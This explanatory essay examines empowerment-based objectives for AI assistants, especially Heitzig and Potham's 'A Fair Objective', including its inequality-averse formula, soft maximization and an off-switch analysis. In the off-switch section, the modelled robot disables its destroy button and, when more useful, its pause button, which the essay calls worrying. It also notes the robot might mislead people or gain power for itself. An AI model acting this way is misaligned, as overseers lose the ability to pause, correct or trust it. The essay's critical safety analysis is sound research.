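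Yang and colleagues' calculation may also miss some of the power a bystander loses. It assumes that the assistant will move at random for the next three steps, so it includes the effect of an obstacle already in place, but not of an assistant that would block the bystander whichever way they turned.

The simplest fix is joint empowerment, where the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward.

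However, the user earned less reward than with an assistant that considered only the user's empowerment. The difference was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$), but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the loss. Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd. Whoever chooses equal weights also has to justify them to a user who gets less help as a result.

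### Giving more weight to the least powerful

A sum doesn't distinguish between two people with 2 bits each and a pair in which one person has 4 bits and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power $I_h$ in a way that does:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a higher $\xi$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. With $\xi = 1$ and 2 bits each, the sum inside the logarithm is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, so $P$ is 1. If one person has 4 bits and the other has 0, the sum is $\tfrac1{16} + 1$ and $P$ is about −0.09.

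| Individual power of two people | Plain sum | $P$ at ξ = 1 | $P$ at ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 and 1 bits | 4 | 0.68 | 1.91 |
| 4 and 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| 10 and 1 bits | 11 | 0.997 | 2.00 |

At $\xi = 1$, a pair with 10 bits and 1 bit scores slightly lower than a pair with 2 bits each, even though it has almost three times as many bits in total.

*A Fair Objective* derives this formula from axioms, as it does for individual power. The axioms require, for instance, that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, and that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves it unchanged. The resulting formula strongly protects a person's last bit. At $\xi = 1$, if someone drops from 1 bit to 0, no gain to one other person who started with 1 bit can make up for it. If two others started with 1 bit and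 gained equally, each would have to rise above 2 bits. In general, the gains of up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people can't make up for the loss, so $\xi = 20$ would protect one person's last bit against any gains to a million others. The paper acknowledges that this may seem extreme and defends it on the grounds of minimal individual rights.

Heitzig and Potham then apply the same kind of formula to the future. A parameter $\eta$ controls how strongly the score penalizes moments when aggregate power is low, and a third parameter, $\rho$, controls how strongly it penalizes unlucky outcomes. With all the parameters at 1, the robot prefers a certain aggregate power of 1 bit to a coin toss between 4 bits and 0, which scores 0.91.

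This way of adding things up would give a robot that could influence births a reason to prevent them. Every person adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm, and the robot tries to keep that sum small. Adding a third person with 2 bits to the pair with 2 bits each lowers $P$ from 1 to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. Every moment also adds a positive term, so a future that ends early scores higher than one that continues, unless the model keeps counting the final state.

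Heitzig and Potham avoid the first problem by keeping the list of people fixed, and they expect difficulties with population ethics in very large applications. Designers would have to solve both problems before using the formula for decisions that affect who will exist or how long people will live.

### Soft maximization

Any measure of power is likely to leave something out. A robot that pushes the measure as high as possible might sacrifice whatever is missing. *A Fair Objective* therefore recommends soft maximization, in which the robot prefers higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the best one. If $Q(a)$ is the long-term score in bits after action $a$, the probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to

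$$2^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the robot acts at random, and as $\beta$ increases, it chooses the best action more reliably. If one of two actions is better by 1 bit, the robot picks it 67% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 5$. Designers have to weigh the harm from actions that the measure correctly scores as bad against the harm from actions that it wrongly scores as good.

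This limits how hard the robot exploits an error in the measure, but if a harmful action and a harmless one have the same score, the robot is still equally likely to take either. The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions, because soft maximization, unlike channel capacity, is affected by duplicates. If there are a thousand versions of the worse action and one of the better, the robot at $\beta = 5$ picks the better one about 3% of the time.

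### Commitments and off switches

Heitzig and Potham prove that their robot has a reason to tell people what it will do and commit to it. Suppose the robot will unlock one of two exits, and a person has to start walking toward one before it does. A person who has to guess gets out half the time, but always gets out if the robot commits to the left exit in advance. The robot loses nothing by committing, because it would have unlocked that exit anyway.

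The proof covers one perfectly rational person who believes the robot's commitment and whose goals don't depend on whether the robot makes one. Real robots couldn't describe their whole policy, so the paper also considers buttons that each commit the robot to a different policy. The robot would choose policies that together serve as wide a range of the person's goals as possible.

The example with off switches is less reassuring. A person has 90 bits of individual power without the robot's help and 100 with it. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds 1 bit, because the person can choose whether to press it. But the robot expects to be paused by the person for a share $p$ of the time, and the person loses the 10 bits of help during each pause. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot leaves the pause button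 working if $p$ is below about 1/11. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would make that loss permanent.

One step of the proof doesn't match the paper's definitions, which affects the threshold. For one person, the definitions give each moment a term of $2^{-\xi\eta I}$, but the proof uses $I^{-\xi\eta}$. If we use the definitions with $\xi\eta = 1$ and the robot's help is worth 10 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if $p$ is below about 1 in 1,000. If its help is worth 2 bits, it accepts pauses up to about a third of the time.

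With either formula, a more useful robot has more reason to disable its pause button. This is worrying because people may most need to pause a system they have come to depend on.

The proofs about commitments and off switches also assume a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action. They don't strictly apply to the robot that the paper recommends, which sometimes takes lower-scoring actions.

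### Effects without a proof

*A Fair Objective* also predicts some behaviour without formal analysis, and most of it is welcome. The robot would tend to follow social norms, since people reach their goals more easily when others behave as they expect. It would give someone something dangerous only if it thought that person would most probably not be harmed by it, and it would be even more reluctant if it could harm others. If money converts steadily into power, the robot would usually divide money equally.

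Heitzig and Potham also concede that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another, or gain more power for itself than it gives to people. For instance, a robot that publishes its research might be the only one able to understand some of the findings. They leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so raises people's aggregate power. But they recommend soft maximization because their measure of power may be wrong, so a higher score is only weak evidence that these effects are acceptable.

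Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to limit people's dependence on the robot. When planning, the robot would assume a small chance at every step that it will stop working, act at random or even start minimizing human power. This would give it a reason to teach people to manage without it, and to avoid gaining abilities that could do great harm if its objective were reversed. The formula doesn't show how well this would work in practice, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the whole design fail, including its model of the world and its list of goals.
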